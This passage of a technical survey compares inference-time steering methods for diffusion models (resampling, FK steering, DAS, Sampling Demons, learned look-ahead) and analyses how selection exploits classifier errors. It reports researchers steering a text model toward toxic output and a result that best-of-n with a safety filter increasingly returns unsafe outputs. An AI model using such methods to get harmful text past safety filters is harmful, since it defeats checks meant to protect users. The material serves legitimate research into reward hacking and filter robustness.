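Classifier mistakes also matter more when good samples are rare. If a classifier accepts every good sample and 1% of the bad ones, 2% of the accepted samples are bad when one base sample in three is good, and 91% are bad when only one in a thousand is good.

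### Copying promising samples during generation

Best-of-n spends as much computation on hopeless candidates as on promising ones. Particle resampling, which comes from a statistical method called sequential Monte Carlo, drops poor candidates before they are finished:

1. Start k samples from different noise and denoise them to a checkpoint.
2. Compute each sample's denoised estimate and score it with the classifier.
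3. Give each sample the weight (score now / score at the last checkpoint)^ω. At the first checkpoint, the earlier score counts as 1.
4. Draw k samples from the current ones with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This copies some samples and drops others.
5. Continue denoising to the next checkpoint, where fresh noise will have made the copies differ, and return to step 2.

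Here is one round with four candidates and ω = 1:

| Candidate | Last score | Score now | Weight | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 45% | 1.8 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.2 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 25% | 1.0 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 25% | 1.0 |

C scores higher than D but gets the same weight, because its score of 0.80 already counted in the previous round. With so few candidates, chance strongly affects which ones survive. B disappears in 81% of such rounds, but A, the best candidate, also disappears in 9%.

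The sampler can combine resampling with gradient guidance, using the guided steps as proposals for the new positions to be weighted. To correct for the guidance, it multiplies each weight by the probability density of the step under the plain sampler divided by its density under the guided one. Suppose guidance shifted the mean of A's last step by half a standard deviation and A landed exactly at the shifted mean. The factor is then e^(−1/8) ≈ 0.88, and A's weight falls from 1.8 to 1.59.

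The score ratios from successive checkpoints multiply to r(x_0)^ω because the intermediate scores cancel. The samples therefore approach the strengthened target p(x) · r(x)^ω as the number of candidates grows, even if the intermediate scores are poor.

This guarantee means little with four candidates, since a sample dropped by mistake can't return. Such mistakes are likely early in sampling. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* that denoised estimates were essentially random at the highest noise levels, even for a simple two-dimensional distribution.

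### Feynman-Kac steering

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this procedure as Feynman-Kac (FK) steering. FK steering works with any scorer, with or without gradients, and with any weighting rule whose factors multiply to the right total.

They steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, a learned preference score, using four candidates and returning the highest-scoring image at the end. The steering did not use the other two measures, GenEval and HPS. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers and colours, and HPS is another learned preference score.

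| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.187 | 0.45 | 0.245 | 2.4 s |
| Gradient guidance | 0.668 | 0.45 | 0.245 | 20 s |
| Best of 4 | 0.737 | 0.52 | 0.265 | not given |
| FK steering | 0.898 | 0.54 | 0.263 | 8.1 s |
| FK steering with gradient proposals | 1.290 | 0.56 | 0.268 | 55 s |

Gradient guidance raised the score it was following but hardly changed the other two. FK steering improved all three and took less than half as long. However, best-of-4 did almost as well as FK steering on the two scores not used for steering.

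Resampling has a clearer advantage when the wanted property is rare. To test whether the method could expose dangerous behaviour, Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model towards toxic language. The classifier used for steering labelled 0.4% of the unsteered texts toxic. Best-of-8 raised this to 5.0%, and resampling with eight candidates raised it to 25.0%. Gradient guidance reached 22.3%, but its texts were much less fluent. Best-of-8 can raise the rate at most eightfold, so the true base rate was probably somewhat higher than 0.4%.

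Using a classifier trained on noisy samples improved the resampling result to 39.0%. The result was 38.0% when measured with a separate classifier, so it did not come only from exploiting the first classifier. With a second text model, the two classifiers differed more, at 64.7% and 51.7%.

Noise-aware scores also helped with images. Singhal and colleagues steered an ImageNet model towards a chosen class, using gradient proposals and four candidates. The average probability of that class was at most 0.65 with denoised estimates and 0.88 with a noise-aware classifier.

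### DAS and Sampling Demons

*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces DAS, a sampler that always uses gradients to propose candidates. Each step shifts the mean as in classifier guidance, and resampling weights correct for the shift. Both the shift and the weights rise from zero to full strength, over about 90 of 100 steps in the recommended setting. This gradual increase, called tempering, keeps unreliable early estimates from determining which candidates survive.

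They steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 by aesthetic score and used ImageReward as a held-out check. With tempering, four or eight candidates were enough to get high values of both. Without it, sampling over-optimised the aesthetic score and gave low ImageReward values even with 32 candidates, so the corrected weights alone don't prevent over-optimisation when candidates are few.

Kim, Kim and Park also tested DAS in a setting closer to learning from human labels, where only 1,024 scores from a judge were available. They trained a surrogate model on those scores to supply the gradients. DAS reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 and an ImageReward of 1.25, while a fine-tuning method limited to the same number of scores reached 6.88 and −0.31. The judge was a neural network, so the experiment didn't test the effect of inconsistent human labels. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models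 via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) comes closer to good/bad labels by using the logarithm of a binary classifier's probability as the reward in DAS.

*Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2024) steers the sampler without gradients. At each step, the method draws several noises (16, for example) and finishes a preview image from each. It then adds all the noises together, without copying or dropping any, giving positive weights to those whose previews scored above average and negative weights to the rest. The sampler rescales the sum to the typical length of random noise and uses it for the actual step.

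The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. DOODL is a method that optimises the noise with gradients.

| Method | Score used for steering | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5 s |
| Sampling Demons | Aesthetic | 7.35 | −0.03 | 18 min |
| Sampling Demons | PickScore | 6.14 | 1.39 | 18 min |
| Sampling Demons | Four scores combined | 6.53 | 1.81 | 18 min |
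| DOODL | Aesthetic | 5.59 | −0.68 | 18 min |

In the same 18 minutes, best-of-n reached an aesthetic score of 6.32. Yeh and colleagues argue that working without gradients makes their method, Sampling Demons, more resistant to reward hacking, and DOODL's lower ImageReward fits this view. But when Sampling Demons optimized the aesthetic score, that score rose by two points and ImageReward did not improve. PickScore was a better guide because optimizing it improved both the aesthetic score and ImageReward.

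### Better forecasts of the finished sample

Two papers from 2026 try to judge unfinished samples more accurately. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, learn a look-ahead function, called a twisting function, that estimates

ψ_t(x_t) = E[ r(x_0)^ω | x_t ]

when the reward is ω · log r. This is the same average that exact guidance needs. The sampler uses it to choose better steps, instead of only dropping candidates after poor ones. If ψ_t were exact, all candidates would have equal weights and resampling would be unnecessary.

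The method learns ψ_t in rounds. It generates a few samples, weights them by reward, and fits a network to the weighted set, so it doesn't need the reward's gradient. With so few samples, one lucky result could dominate the fit, so the method limits how far each round can move from the last by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, for example, weights of 9 and 1 become 3 and 1.

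Wang, Yang and colleagues compared methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the steering score:

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.267 |
| FK steering, 4 candidates | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.261 |
| Best of 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| FK steering, 8 candidates | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
| Learned look-ahead, 8 candidates in total | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

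The new method achieved the highest ImageReward, but best-of-8 did better on both held-out measures. FK steering did worse than best-of-n at both sizes, contrary to what Singhal and colleagues found. This may be because copies share much of their history, so the final choice is among less varied samples.

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) also reports that FK steering scored slightly below best-of-4 on GenEval with SDXL, 61.4 against 63.0. The paper's method, TRAILMIX, replaces the blurred denoised estimate with a preview made in a few coarse denoising steps. At each checkpoint it also chooses the smallest guidance strength at which the weighted average score reaches a fixed target, so a prompt that the base model already handles well gets little steering.

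With four candidates on SDXL, TRAILMIX scored 69.4 on GenEval and best-of-8 scored 69.2, but TRAILMIX used 928 passes through the diffusion network instead of 1,600. For prompts that combine several unusual objects, GPT-4o rated TRAILMIX's images at 69.0 out of 100, compared with 62.7 for best-of-8. This is the strongest evidence here that resampling can beat simple selection, because the evaluators were separate from the scorer. The advantage depends on having enough candidates, since TRAILMIX did worse than both best-of-n and FK steering with only two.

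### How selection exploits the scorer

In the earlier example of over-optimisation, 88% of base samples are good with r = 0.9, 11% are bad with r = 0.1, and 1% are bad but misclassified as good, with r = 0.99. Best-of-n returns a misclassified sample whenever the n candidates include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

| n | Bad samples returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 3.2% |
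| 3 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 4.0% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The best choice is n = 3, which still returns twice as many bad samples as exact rejection sampling at its best strength. A simpler rule, stopping at the first sample with r above 0.5, does better than either. Only 1.1% of its outputs are bad, and it needs 1.12 draws on average. Once a sample is acceptable, searching for a higher score mainly finds the classifier's mistakes.

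Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove a more general version for systems that filter outputs with a safety model and return the one with the highest reward. If unsafe outputs that pass the filter dominate the highest rewards, the chance of returning one approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. This can happen no matter how small the filter's average error is.

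They also show that keeping selection close to the filtered distribution limits the damage. C, the average factor by which selection made the returned samples more common, measures the departure from that distribution. If 1% of accepted samples are unsafe and C is at most 2, at most 11% of returned samples are unsafe, though limiting C doesn't remove the unsafe samples that were already accepted.

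*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of language models on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as best-of-n considers more answers. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) selected ImageNet samples by the scores of two image classifiers. As the search grew, the samples lost variety and eventually collapsed onto a few modes. The researchers call this verifier hacking, although loss of variety alone doesn't show that the classifiers were wrong about individual images.

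Jain and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used FK steering to push Stable Diffusion towards high aesthetic scores on 45 animal prompts. FK steering scored higher than best-of-n and their own tree search at every computing budget, but they saw "severe over-optimization on all prompts". They judged this from the images and did not run a human study. Since they ran FK steering without gradients, misleading gradients can't explain the failure.

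Repeated selection can make rare samples much more common than best-of-n can. Best-of-4 makes a sample at most four times as common, while four rounds of resampling among four candidates, followed by a final choice, can make it up to 4^5 = 1,024 times as common. The compounding that helped find rare toxic texts can therefore also find rare errors in the scorer. Off-distribution error also becomes a problem again, because a sample that the base model produces once in 100,000 draws is unlikely to resemble any of a few dozen labelled ones.

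Selection may exploit different classifier errors than gradient methods do, though. *Spectral Evolution Search* attributes the failures of gradient methods to high-frequency patterns, which an ordinary sample from the base model is unlikely to contain. Selection is therefore more likely to find recognisable images that the classifier misjudges.

Jain and colleagues reduce over-optimisation with a tree search that finishes many samples and passes their scores back to the partial samples they came from. The search therefore favours branches with many good outcomes over a branch with one exceptional score. On text-to-image generation, it matched best-of-n with as little as a fifth of the computation.

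It can also help to use one classifier for gradients and another for selection, because a sample that exploits the gradient classifier must then also score well on the other to be selected. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) found that this consistently gave better results on ImageNet than using one classifier for both. It also helps to evaluate images with a different model from the one that selected them. In an example from *Flash-BoN* (2026), ImageReward did both, and it gave a high score to an image that did not really match its prompt.

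None of these experiments used a scorer trained on a few dozen labels, but Yeh and colleagues did test selection without a learned scorer. At each step, one of the researchers picked the previews closest to a reference photograph of a cat from a set of 16. The picked previews counted as +1 and the rest as −1. As measured by a separate image network, the final image resembled the photograph more closely than an ordinary sample did. This method has no classifier to exploit, but a person must judge 16 previews at every guided step of every image.
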